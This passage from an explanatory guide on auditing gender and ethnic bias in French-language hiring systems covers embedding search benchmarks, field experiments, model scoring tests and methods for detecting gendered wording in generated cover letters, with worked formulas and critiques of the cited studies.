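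A likely reason is that French and Spanish texts use the masculine both for men and for the job in general, so the masculine form's embedding stays close to the job's general meaning. The feminine is rarer and nearly always refers to women. In the worked example, suppose "développeuse" is further from neutral, with −2 as its third number. The similarity to the neutral advertisement is then 0.965 for the man's version and 0.914 for the woman's. Neutral wording in the advertisement may therefore reduce the disadvantage but not remove it.

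### Grammatical gender in newer models

Current search models recalculate a word's embedding for each sentence, so results from fixed embeddings may not carry over. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, looked for the grammatical gender direction in models that work this way. For French they used CamemBERT, a French model, and the multilingual models mBERT and XLM-R. They placed 5,998 inanimate nouns in simple template sentences and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing them.

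They compared three ways of estimating the direction. The simplest subtracts the average embedding of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine ones. The other two, a support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, find the direction that best separates the two groups. Subtracting a good estimate from every word should remove the difference between masculine and feminine nouns for objects but preserve the difference between "directeur" and "directrice", which is partly a difference in meaning. On a combined measure of both aims, averaged over Spanish and French, the simplest method scored 0.870, the support vector machine 0.771 and discriminant analysis 0.578.

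With CamemBERT and the template sentences, the simple method removed 99 percent of the gap for objects and left 78 percent of the gap for 100 pairs of job titles. With Wikipedia sentences, it removed 98 percent and left 73 percent. Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the cleanest direction. Templates removed slightly more of the gap for objects in all six combinations of language and model, but Wikipedia sentences had the better combined score in three of them.

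The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of how the researchers measured the gaps. According to one passage, they measured them along the direction they had just subtracted, where no gap could remain. The percentages only make sense if the researchers used the direction that separates women from men, as described in another passage.

On that reading, newer models still have a trace of grammatical gender, and most of the difference between masculine and feminine job titles remains after subtracting it. But Xiao and Li didn't rank anything, so finding out whether these differences change a shortlist requires a direct test.

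### Searching with a job title

The simplest test runs the same search twice, with the masculine and the feminine form of a job title. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, did this in French, Spanish, German and Portuguese with five multilingual models. Each search ranked the same list of job titles. They calculated the share of titles that the two rankings had in common in the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on down the list, then averaged these shares. Identical rankings score 1, but even a complete reversal of a long list scores about 0.3, because both rankings contain the same titles.

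In French, the models scored between 0.927 and 0.945. These scores are hard to interpret on their own. In the researchers' most extreme Spanish example, the E5 base model's top 20 results for "abogado" (lawyer, masculine) included two titles for associates or assistants. Its top 20 for "abogada" (lawyer, feminine) included eight titles for associates, assistants or interns. A woman searching with her own title would have seen more junior jobs. The researchers corrected the Spanish translations by hand but left the French ones from Google Translate uncorrected, so some of the French differences may come from bad translations.

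Later systems did better. According to *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025), a report on a competition in matching job titles, the best systems scored above 0.97 on average in Spanish and German without taking specific steps against gender bias. One team translated all the titles into English, which removed the gender marks.

Models sometimes do better with the feminine form of a job title. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) had five models suggest official occupation codes for 39 German job titles, each in its masculine and feminine forms. Depending on the model and the reference texts, 54 to 82 percent of the pairs received at least one different code among the top five. OpenAI's model usually included the correct code more often for the feminine form, by up to 18 percentage points, though that is only about seven of the 39 titles.

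### The Malt benchmark

The most detailed test of complete French profiles also comes from Malt. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, published 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles. A Gemini model wrote them from summaries of about 660,000 real profiles, covering 134 occupations. The benchmark also has 200 project briefs and 200 short search queries. (Malt's researchers have studied hiring scores too, in a separate paper by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026).)

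Another Gemini model wrote a second version of each of 669 profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, with the person's gender switched. It changed pronouns, grammatical agreement and job titles, and was told to leave everything else alone. In one French profile, "un consultant expérimenté spécialisé" (an experienced specialist consultant) became "une consultante expérimentée spécialisée", which changes all four words.

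The researchers then tested 11 open embedding models. For each brief, they ranked one version of a profile against all the other candidates, whose profiles stayed the same. They then replaced it with its twin and ranked it again. A version's rank is 1 plus the number of other candidates with a higher similarity, and the rank difference is

Δ = rank of the man's version − rank of the woman's version

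Rank 1 is best, so a positive Δ means the woman's version ranked better. The benchmark reports three measures, each covering something the others don't.

**Top-10 overlap** shows whether both versions reach the first ten results:

overlap = cases with both versions in the top 10 / cases with at least one version in the top 10

If at least one version reaches the top ten in 50 cases and both do in 10 of them, the overlap is 0.20.

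**Mean rank shift** is the average absolute value of Δ. It includes candidates far down the list, so a move from 2,000th to 2,300th place raises it even though no recruiter would notice.

**Rank-biserial correlation** shows the direction. The auditor leaves out cases in which Δ is zero, sorts the rest by size and numbers them from the smallest to the largest. W⁺ is the sum of these numbers for cases that favour the woman's version, and W⁻ is the sum for cases that favour the man's:

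correlation = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

If the differences are +2, −5, −40 and −300, their numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so W⁺ is 1, W⁻ is 9 and the correlation is −0.8. The correlation would be −1 if every difference favoured the man's version, even by a single place, so it needs to be read together with the rank shift.

The results for the 200 briefs differ sharply between languages. The ranges below cover all 11 models.

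| Language | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank shift (places) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 0.00 to 0.46 |
| Dutch | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| French | 0.00 to 0.83 | 106 to 525 |
| Spanish | 0.33 to 1.00 | 80 to 471 |
| German | 0.00 to 0.84 | 97 to 457 |

The English results also show why the correlation can mislead. The average shift was less than half a place for both E5 base and Qwen3, so the bias made no practical difference. Yet the correlations were −0.99 for E5 base and 0.98 for Qwen3, which look like extreme biases in opposite directions.

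The models differ widely in French. In the next table, accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks the most suitable profiles at the top. Accuracy covers the whole benchmark, while the other columns cover only French.

| Model | Accuracy | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank shift | Rank-biserial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic Embed v2 large | 0.72 | 0.74 | 114 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 106 | −0.22 |
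| PPLX Embed | 0.65 | 0.54 | 122 | −0.24 |
| Arctic Embed large | 0.61 | 0.67 | 109 | 0.03 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 198 | −0.82 |
| Arctic Embed medium | 0.59 | 0.62 | 162 | −0.03 |
| Arctic Embed small | 0.54 | 0.75 | 127 | −0.15 |
| E5 large | 0.53 | 0.14 | 431 | −0.96 |
| BGE-m3 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 152 | −0.36 |
| E5 base | 0.47 | 0.20 | 525 | −0.99 |
| E5 small | 0.46 | 0.00 | 310 | −0.93 |

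E5 base almost always ranked the man's version higher. Its average shift was 525 places, about 13 percent of the list. When at least one version of a French profile reached the top ten, both did in only a fifth of cases. Qwen3 had the highest overlap and the smallest shift, though it also somewhat favoured men.

Arctic Embed v2 large was the most accurate model and had almost no preference for either gender in French, so low bias and high accuracy are compatible. But its overlap of 0.74 means that in about a quarter of the cases where one version reached the top ten, the other didn't. Some women and some men therefore lost a place on the shortlist because of their gender.

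Model size did not reliably predict bias. E5 large has about as many parameters as Arctic Embed v2 large, but its correlation was −0.96. Query length also affected the results for some models. With short queries, E5 large's correlation in French was −0.56, and Qwen3 slightly favoured women, at 0.11. E5 base hardly changed, with an overlap of 0.18, a shift of 430 places and a correlation of −0.95. Auditors should therefore test the kind of search that recruiters run.

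### How far the results can be trusted

The finding that the E5 models strongly favor men is convincing because it holds across three model sizes and in French, Spanish and German. The smaller differences between models are less certain.

Few cases determine the top-10 overlap. If the twins are spread evenly over the five languages, about 134 are in French, or 3.3 percent of the 4,019 profiles. If these reached the top 10 as often as the other profiles, they would take only about 67 of the 2,000 top-10 places across the 200 briefs. Jouanneau and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling the briefs but not the profiles, so the intervals don't reflect the uncertainty from using so few profiles.

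The rank shift uses every case, but most of the shifts happen far below the results a recruiter would look at. Jouanneau and colleagues recommend relying on the overlap for effects near the top. Editing four or more words might also move a profile, even if the edit has nothing to do with gender. The benchmark has no control for this, such as a third version with a few gender-neutral synonyms, so it is unclear how much of Qwen3's 106-place shift comes from gender. The correlation is less vulnerable, because random movements would favour women about as often as men.

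The benchmark changes the gender of the profiles but not of the briefs. If a French brief asks for "un développeur", the man's version of a profile may rank higher partly because its wording matches the brief, as in the worked example. An auditor can check this by writing each brief in masculine, feminine and neutral forms. If the man's version also ranks higher for a feminine brief, matching wording can't be the explanation.

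Names didn't vary either. Jouanneau and colleagues point out that many search systems exclude them to reduce discrimination, so leaving them out is realistic. But the perfect overlap in English doesn't show that the models treat Sophie and Nicolas alike, because the English twins differed only in a few pronouns, if at all. The researchers cite an earlier audit that added names to English résumés and found significant disparities. The benchmark also can't test ethnic origin.

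The number of words that differ between twin profiles varies by language, and the researchers haven't yet counted these edits. Many Dutch profiles may have had nothing to change, since all 11 models had a rank shift of 0.00 in Dutch. The difference between the Dutch and French results is therefore partly due to wording.

Only one member of the research team, a specialist in algorithmic fairness, checked the twins for errors, including changes to technical terms and to the gender of other people in the text. Such errors were rare, but with a second reader the team could have estimated how many the first one missed.

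Finally, a model's rankings can look stable because it handles French poorly. The small, medium and large versions of the first Arctic Embed are mainly English models. They may match profiles by terms such as "WordPress" and "HTML5", which are the same in every language, and make little use of French endings. The small version even had a perfect top-10 overlap in Spanish, although its average shift was 100 places. An auditor can distinguish fair treatment from poor handling of French by measuring accuracy separately on French texts with few international terms. If the model can't find the right accountant in those texts, similar results for "directeur" and "directrice" aren't evidence of fairness.

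## Testing scores and yes-or-no decisions

Once a candidate is on the shortlist, a recruiter may ask a language model to score the application, or to answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer an interview. Researchers have asked thousands of French employers almost the same question, so an auditor working in French can compare a model's answers with those of people.

### The French field experiment

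Between December 2019 and April 2021, with a break during the first Covid lockdown, researchers replied to 2,400 job advertisements across mainland France. Each employer received four fictitious applications, from a woman and a man with French names and a woman and a man with North African names. The jobs ranged from kitchen assistant to restaurant manager. The researchers rotated the names between CVs from one advertisement to the next, so that no group always had the best CV.

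According to *Discrimination à l'embauche des personnes d'origine supposée maghrébine* (2021), a report by Dares, the labour ministry's statistics service, employers showed interest in 33.3 percent of applications with French names and 22.8 percent of those with North African names, a relative gap of 31.5 percent. A candidate with a North African name therefore has to send about one and a half times as many applications to get as many positive replies. The relative gap was 45 percent in low-skilled jobs and 18 percent for managers who supervise staff.

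Earlier French experiments, most of them limited to a few occupations or employers, found ratios between 1.3 and 4. In *Discrimination à l'embauche*, Arnoult and Rémy compared employers' responses with the text of their advertisements. Employers favoured French names more often when hiring for a short fixed-term contract than for a permanent job, and less often when they asked for higher qualifications.

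The next table shows the percentage of applications that received a positive reply. The North African figures combine the rates Dares gives for before and after the lockdown.

| Applicants | French names | North African names |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.4 | 23.9 |
| Men | 33.2 | 21.7 |

Women and men with French names did equally well on average. But IPP, the research institute that ran the experiment with Dares, found in *Gender discrimination in hiring* (2021) that employers favoured men in low-skilled jobs and women in managerial ones, mainly in occupations where most workers are men.

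Breda, Jacquemet and colleagues (2022) point out in *La discrimination à l'embauche selon le sexe* that, among applicants with North African names, women received more positive replies than men. Dares concludes that discrimination by origin is similar for both sexes. The two findings are compatible, since the penalty for a North African name was 9.5 percentage points for women and 11.5 for men, and Dares found no significant difference between them.

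IPP describes the CVs as differing only in the applicant's name. But gendered words in a French cover letter have to match the name, so the experiment can't separate employers' reactions to "Claire" from their reactions to "motivée". Breda and colleagues also report that reply rates varied noticeably between first names of the same sex and origin.

### A French-language test of Gemini

The nearest equivalent with a language model comes from Malt, the freelance platform whose search benchmark the previous section described. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast, inexpensive Google model from early 2025 that Malt was using. They wrote 16 project briefs and 10,800 profiles of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and hidden parts of a website. Pairing every profile with every brief gave 172,800 combinations. All the texts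 and instructions were in French.

The profiles varied in skills, experience, price, education, reputation on the platform and several other attributes. Each profile's first name suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. The researchers left out Arabic women because they are very rare among the platform's developers, so the study can't be compared with the field experiment for that group.

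For each pair, Gemini gave a score out of ten for the probability that the client would hire the freelancer, with 2.5 meaning 25 percent. The researchers asked three times and averaged the scores, which differed for fewer than 3 percent of pairs. They used a regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the score. The reference candidate was a European man with a master's degree who matched the brief in every respect.

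| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female European name | +0.002 |
| Arabic male name | +0.001 |

Neither name effect was statistically significant. On this scale, 0.002 points is 0.02 percentage points, compared with a gap of 10.5 percentage points between French and North African names among French employers. The employers' gap is in actual contacts and Gemini's is in estimated chances, but Gemini still hardly responded to the name on average in this task.

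### What the Gemini average hides

Hoffmann and colleagues also checked whether the model weighed the same attribute differently for different groups. An Arabic man who matched the brief perfectly scored 0.026 points less than an equivalent European man. But Gemini penalized Arabic men 0.071 points less for lacking experience, so an inexperienced Arabic man scored about 0.045 points more than his European equivalent. An Arabic man with no record on the platform scored 0.094 points less than his European equivalent. These differences largely cancel out in the average.

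Gemini was stricter with women about experience in the client's industry and about asking for too little money, but more lenient about a lack of experience. Women and Arabic men also scored slightly lower when the contract was remote.

The effects are too small to support the conclusion by Hoffmann and colleagues that the model applies fundamentally different criteria to different groups. Even 0.094 points is less than one percentage point on the model's own scale, and the researchers based their margins of error on only 16 briefs, which is few for their method. They also conclude that minority candidates lose more for a partial skill match, but their detailed results show that Arabic men lost less for a skills mismatch.

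The results were more worrying when the researchers repeated the test with writers of search-optimised web content. Women's names lowered the score significantly on average, and Arabic names raised it slightly. Most of these writers are women, while about 90 percent of the platform's full-stack developers have men's names. A result of "no gender gap" for developers therefore doesn't carry over to other jobs, even with the same platform, model and language.

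The researchers also had Gemini rank three profiles at a time, and names then accounted for a larger share of the total effect of all attributes. But experience and reputation accounted for smaller shares, so the names' share could have grown even if the effect of names had stayed the same. The instruction printed for the ranking test also calls for a score for a single profile, so it is unclear how the model produced the rankings.

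### Did the grammar change too?

Hoffmann and colleagues print one of their profiles in English translation, that of "Marie", with the headline "Full Stack Developer (female)". The French headline was therefore probably feminine, such as "développeuse". The title of the printed brief has no such note, so it was probably masculine. If so, the researchers changed at least the job title along with the name.

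The effect of 0.002 points would then combine the effects of the name and the title. Perhaps neither mattered, or the model raised Marie's score slightly for her name and lowered it by the same amount because "développeuse" didn't match the brief. The two-by-two design with Sophie and Nicolas could distinguish these cases. The study also lacks a recognition test, although the different treatment of Arabic men's experience suggests that the names had some influence on the model.

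### How to measure a preference that the answer hides

A score out of ten can hide small differences, and a yes-or-no answer can hide even more. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, therefore measured the probability of "yes" before the model picked an answer. They work at Anthropic and tested its Claude 2.0 model, released in July 2023.

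They had a language model suggest 96 kinds of decision and write a short case for each. They removed the unsuitable ones and kept 70, from making a job offer and approving a loan to granting a visa and going on a date. Each case has arguments on both sides and ends with a question where "yes" favors the person described. One begins with a "30-year-old white female accountant" who has excellent references but little experience.

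The researchers filled in the person's details in two ways. In the explicit version, they stated age, gender and race. Nine ages, three genders and five races gave 135 people for each of the 70 cases, or 9,450 questions. In the implicit version, they stated the age but used a name to suggest gender and race.

They then converted each probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no":

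L = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and have raw scores a and b, the log-odds are simply a − b. The discrimination score for a group is the average difference in log-odds between that group and a 60-year-old White man:

discrimination score = L(group) − L(reference)

A positive score means that the model favours the group. To turn log-odds back into a probability, the auditor calculates

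P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A score of +1 raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent. The same score changes the probability less when it starts near 0 or 100 percent. A drop of 0.2, as in the first section's example with "il" and "elle", lowers a probability of 73 percent to 69 percent, but lowers 99 percent only to 98.8 percent. Log-odds show small preferences even when the answer is nearly certain, but percentage points are a better guide to whether those preferences would affect anyone.

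Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-binary people over men, favoured every other racial group over White people, and was less favourable to people over 60. When only a name signalled gender and race, the differences in favour of minority groups were much smaller, and the difference for Black people was no longer significant.

There are at least two possible reasons why stating a person's race or gender has more effect than using a name. The model may often fail to infer race or gender from the name, as newer models did with Black American names in the recognition tests described earlier. Or the word "Black" or "female" may itself draw attention to fairness, even if the model can infer the same information from the name. A recognition test on the same texts could help distinguish between these explanations. For a hiring audit, using names is more realistic, because few CVs state the applicant's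 race.

### The same decisions in Dutch and English

Huijzer and Chen (2025), working with the Dutch employment agency UWV, translated the 70 cases into Dutch and replaced American details such as "State Department". Their paper, *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5, whose main versions date from 2023, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The cases described people of three ages, two genders and six backgrounds, including Turkish, Moroccan and Dutch. Each person appeared once with gender and background stated and four times with a name instead.

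70 cases × 36 people × 5 versions × 2 languages × 6 instructions = 151,200 prompts

The results below use only the plain instruction. The other five tested ways of reducing bias.

Huijzer and Chen report log-odds. The next table converts them into the percentage chance of "yes" for a typical case, comparing a 65-year-old European American man with a woman who differs from him only in gender.

| Model | Language | Gender cue | Man | Woman | Difference (points) |
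|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | English | stated | 52.0 | 56.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | English | name | 48.4 | 49.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Dutch | stated | 87.5 | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Dutch | name | 88.8 | 90.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | English | stated | 88.3 | 89.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | English | name | 86.6 | 86.7 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | Dutch | stated | 88.2 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | Dutch | name | 90.6 | 90.7 | 0.1 |

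Both models favoured women in every row. With names alone, however, the difference was significant only for GPT-3.5 in Dutch, and a woman's name had almost no effect on GPT-4o's results.

In the GPT-3.5 rows, the comparison between Dutch and English also depends on the scale. Stating that the person is a woman raised the log-odds more in Dutch (0.274) than in English (0.194), but the preference looks stronger in English when measured in percentage points, because the Dutch answers were already close to "yes".

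Many cases had an almost certain answer whoever the person was. When gender and background were stated in English, GPT-4o's average chance of answering "yes" was between 5 and 95 percent in only 18 of the 70 cases. The researchers analysed such open cases separately. In the 19 open cases for GPT-3.5 in Dutch, stating that the person was a woman raised the chance of "yes" by 10.6 points on average. An auditor should therefore try out the cases first and include plenty of borderline ones, because a test reveals little if the model always accepts the candidate.

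### Why Dutch says little about French grammar

Huijzer and Chen found broadly similar patterns in Dutch and English. This is weak evidence about French, because Dutch grammar reveals little more about a person's gender than English grammar does.

The Dutch articles "de" and "het" don't distinguish women from men. Participles don't change with the person's gender either, so "De nieuwe collega is gemotiveerd" (the new colleague is motivated) can describe a woman or a man, whereas French would use "motivée" or "motivé". Adjective endings depend on the noun. Dutch marks a person's gender mainly in pronouns and some job titles, such as "lerares" for a woman teacher. This fits the search benchmark, in which the Dutch profiles never moved.

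Translating a case from English into Dutch therefore changes the language but adds few gender cues, which makes Dutch a useful control. If a model's disparity is the same in English and Dutch but larger in French, the gender cues that French grammar adds are a plausible cause. Dutch results still can't replace French ones.

### Does the prompt's language favour certain names?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that a model favours names that match the language of the prompt. In *Computer says 'no'*, Lippens (2023) tested the 13 June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 on 1,920 real job advertisements from the Flemish employment service in Belgium. For each job, Lippens created 18 CVs that differed only in the name, one for a woman and one for a man from each of nine groups. The model rated each of the 34,560 combinations from 1 to 100 for how likely it was to invite the candidate to an interview.

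Dutch names averaged 67.6 points, and the other names together averaged 65.9. White American names scored about 1.0 point lower than Dutch names, Arab names 1.4 lower and Eastern European names 2.4 lower. Lippens reasons that Dutch and White American candidates both belong to a majority in their own country, so the gap between them probably comes from the prompts all being in Dutch.

But Lippens didn't vary the language. A White American name on a Belgian CV suggests a foreigner, and the model might have favoured the local candidate in an English prompt too. To separate the two explanations, a study would need to test the same names in both languages.

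Huijzer and Chen's results allow a test of Lippens's explanation. If the language of the prompt favours matching names, Dutch names should do better against European American ones when the prompt is in Dutch than when it is in English. With GPT-3.5, the Dutch names were behind by 0.073 log-odds in English and 0.084 in Dutch, almost no change. With GPT-4o, they were ahead by 0.134 in English but behind by 0.118 in Dutch, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

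This doesn't refute Lippens, because the tests differ. Most of the 70 cases had nothing to do with hiring, and Huijzer and Chen used only four names for each combination of background and gender, all suggested by GPT-4o. Lippens used 812 full names and found large differences within groups. One Central African male name scored 7 points lower than another, although Lippens warns that some names appeared too seldom for a reliable comparison. With four names per group, one unusual name could change the result. It is still unclear whether the language of the prompt favours certain names.

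Lippens found no overall difference between women and men, but women with Turkish names scored about 1.2 points lower than men with Turkish names. By contrast, French employers treated women with North African names better than men with North African names.

### When a small gap decides who gets an interview

When a recruiter invites everyone above a certain score, even a gap of one or two points out of 100 can determine who is invited. Lippens calculated what would happen at different cut-offs.

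| Minimum score | Dutch names invited (%) | Other names invited (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 0.92 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 16.0 | 0.85 |

The ratio is the second percentage divided by the first. At the higher cut-off, the difference in percentage points is smaller, but the other candidates are worse off in relative terms. For comparison, the ratio for North African names among French employers was 0.68.

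The cut-off matters because GPT-3.5 gave a score of exactly 50 or 70 in about two thirds of cases. The average gap of 1.7 points therefore probably means that most candidates lost nothing and a few received 50 instead of 70. With a cut-off of 45, nearly everybody would get an interview and the gap in interviews would disappear. An auditor should find out which cut-off the employer uses, or report the results for several.

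Comparing candidates directly can have a similar effect. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Most of the models date from 2024 and early 2025. Rozado tested 70 professions and presented each pair of CVs twice, swapping the names the second time.

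The 22 models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and the preference was significant for each model. Since each pair appeared twice, the share of pairs in which a model chose the woman both times was about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the man both times. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9 percent. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated the labels, the difference disappeared.

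When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only very slightly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. One likely reason is that similar CVs often get the same whole-number score, which can hide a weak preference, whereas a model that must choose between them can't give a tie. An audit of individual scores may therefore miss a preference that affects decisions when a recruiter asks the model to choose between finalists.

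In direct comparisons, the models chose the candidate listed first 63.5 percent of the time, a larger effect than gender had. Rozado swapped the names, so this did not distort the gender result, but it can affect the answer a recruiter gets by asking only once. If the employer's system lists candidates alphabetically, the order could matter more than any cue in the CV.

### Changes in the direction of bias

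French employers favoured French names, while several of the models above favoured women and minority groups. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, argue that the direction of bias has changed between generations of models. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 American job advertisements. Each model answered "yes" or "no" for pairs of candidates whose histories were identical but whose names suggested different races or genders.

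The next table shows five of the models. The third and fourth columns are in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured White candidates in the third column and men in the fourth.

| Model | Release | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | not significant | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
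| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White candidates or men. All the later models favoured Black candidates or showed no clear racial gap, and the results for women were similar. For GPT-5.4 mini, neither the racial nor the gender gap was distinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models fairer first overcorrected and then became more precise.

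The results for the later models are convincing, because the models come from eight companies and each judged 24,024 pairs for race. The claim about generations is weaker, since the audit contains only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, released in July 2023, already favoured women and Black people in the test by Tamkin and colleagues.

GPT-3.5's results also varied between experiments. It favoured men in the American yes-or-no test, showed no overall gender gap when Lippens asked for scores in Dutch, and favoured women in Huijzer and Chen's mixed decisions. The versions may have differed slightly, but the tasks differed much more. A model's release date alone therefore does not predict the direction of its bias.

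The most recent of these experiments, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found higher salary estimates for men. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 realistic American résumés and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini (July 2024) and one model each from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. Each model made estimates in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0 to 2.8 percent higher for men. With GPT-4o mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

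These versions differed in more than the name. The woman might be "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)", described as an "understanding" professional, and the man "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)", described as a "technical" one. Keita and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with 300 résumés and four models, varying the name, title and pronouns separately from the descriptions. The stereotypically male descriptions raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. The man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight, and where this effect was clear, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

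A model can thus recommend women for interviews more often than men and still suggest lower pay for women. An employer who uses a model for both tasks needs to audit both.

### Testing name, grammar and language together

None of these decision experiments varies the name, the grammar and the language independently. Keita and colleagues come closest to separating the name from the wording, but they wrote in English, and "understanding" and "technical" differ in meaning, unlike the French "motivée" and "motivé", which differ only in gender. Huijzer and Chen varied the language, but Dutch has too little gendered grammar to test its effect. Hoffmann and colleagues worked in French but probably changed the name and the job title together.

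A suitable experiment would use the two-by-two design in French and change only the name in English and Finnish. Adding Italian would show whether any effect of grammar found in French also appears in another language with many gendered forms.

Such an experiment has to be large. The number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a disparity, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

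n = 7.84 × d / D²

where d is the share of pairs in which the two versions receive different answers and D is the disparity. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers for 5.8 percent of pairs. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,100 pairs to detect a disparity of two percentage points and about 4,500 to detect one point. The pairs should come from many different jobs and names. Recording the probability of "yes" usually reduces the number needed, since every pair then provides information, including those in which both versions receive the same answer.

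## Testing the gender that models write into French text

In the tests so far, the auditor put a person's gender into a text and measured how the model responded. Models also write texts such as cover letters and medical case reports, and in French they often have to choose a gender for the person in the text. To test which gender a model chooses, the auditor counts the gendered words in its output.

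### Why the model has to choose

A model can write "I am motivated" in an English cover letter without choosing a gender, but in French it has to choose between "motivée" for a woman and "motivé" for a man, even if the user hasn't mentioned a gender. Neutral wording avoids the choice, but a full letter has many places where a gendered word could appear. The first gendered word usually determines the gender used in the rest of the letter, because the model takes its earlier words into account.

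A masculine ending may reflect the default that Doyen and Todirascu observed rather than an inference that the applicant is a man, but a woman has to correct it either way.

### How software detects the writer's gender

The usual method comes from Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *You'll be a nurse, my son!*, a study of cover letters in French and Italian. They set out the rules in a French conference paper, *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs*. Take an invented extract from a letter:

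> Je suis motivée et dynamique. J'ai travaillé comme comptable dans une équipe soudée.

(I am motivated and dynamic. I worked as an accountant in a close-knit team.)

1. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, finds the words that depend on "je" or another first-person singular form. This excludes "soudée", which describes the team.
2. The program checks what kind of word each one is. A noun counts only if it appears in a list of 7,230 nouns for people, so "boulanger" (baker) can count but "table" can't. An adjective or past participle counts only if it describes the writer. "Travaillé" should not count, because it has the same form for everyone.
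3. An epicene word counts only if a gendered article comes before it. "Dynamique" and "comptable" therefore don't count here, but "une comptable" would be feminine.
4. The program counts the remaining markers, and the more frequent gender becomes the label for the whole letter. A letter with no markers is "neutral", and one with equal numbers is "ambiguous".

The extract has one marker, "motivée", so its label is "feminine".

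The program gave the right label to 92.8 percent of 600 letters that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. It misses some masculine markers, so it undercounts masculine letters. The human annotators sometimes overlooked masculine markers too, though all three were native speakers.

Nouns with a fixed gender are another likely source of errors. A man can write "je suis une personne motivée", where "motivée" agrees with "personne", not with him. The published rules don't mention such nouns, so an auditor should test a few such sentences before relying on the labels. The majority rule also hides mistakes within a letter. A letter with five feminine and four masculine markers counts as feminine, although an applicant would have to correct it before sending it.

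### What the models wrote

For the French part of the study, Ducel and colleagues had six models continue letters from openings such as "Je possède un diplôme de coiffure" (I have a diploma in hairdressing). They used 203 occupational fields and four openings, none of which revealed the applicant's gender. In a second experiment, the opening gave the gender, with "je suis diplômé" for a man or "je suis diplômée" for a woman. The two experiments produced more than 52,000 letters. The table shows the percentage of letters with each label.

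| Opening | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gender cue | 42.1 | 20.1 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| "diplômé" | 60.2 | 7.9 | 29.8 | 2.1 |
| "diplômée" | 13.6 | 50.9 | 30.8 | 4.6 |

Without a gender cue, masculine letters were twice as common as feminine ones, but the result depended on the field. Letters for hairdressing, childcare and medical secretarial work were mostly feminine, while those for masonry, electronics and driving construction machinery were mostly masculine. A masculine default can't fully explain this difference, so the models also responded to stereotypes or to the actual share of women in each job.

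The models date from 2023 or earlier, and some wrote poorly. In a check of 100 letters per model, 38 percent of the letters from BLOOM-560m, the smallest model, were off-topic or didn't look like cover letters. These failed letters often contain no gender markers, so the "neutral" column includes them as well as carefully worded letters.

### GenderGap and GenderShift

Two measures summarise these labels. GenderGap is for prompts without a gender cue:

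GenderGap = percentage of masculine texts − percentage of feminine texts

GenderShift is for prompts that do indicate a gender. It is the share of texts that contradict the prompt or are ambiguous:

GenderShift = (texts of the opposite gender + ambiguous texts) / all texts

The next table applies them to two invented sets of ten letters.

| Label | Prompt without a gender cue | Prompt from a woman |
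|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 5 | 1 |
| Feminine | 2 | 6 |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 |
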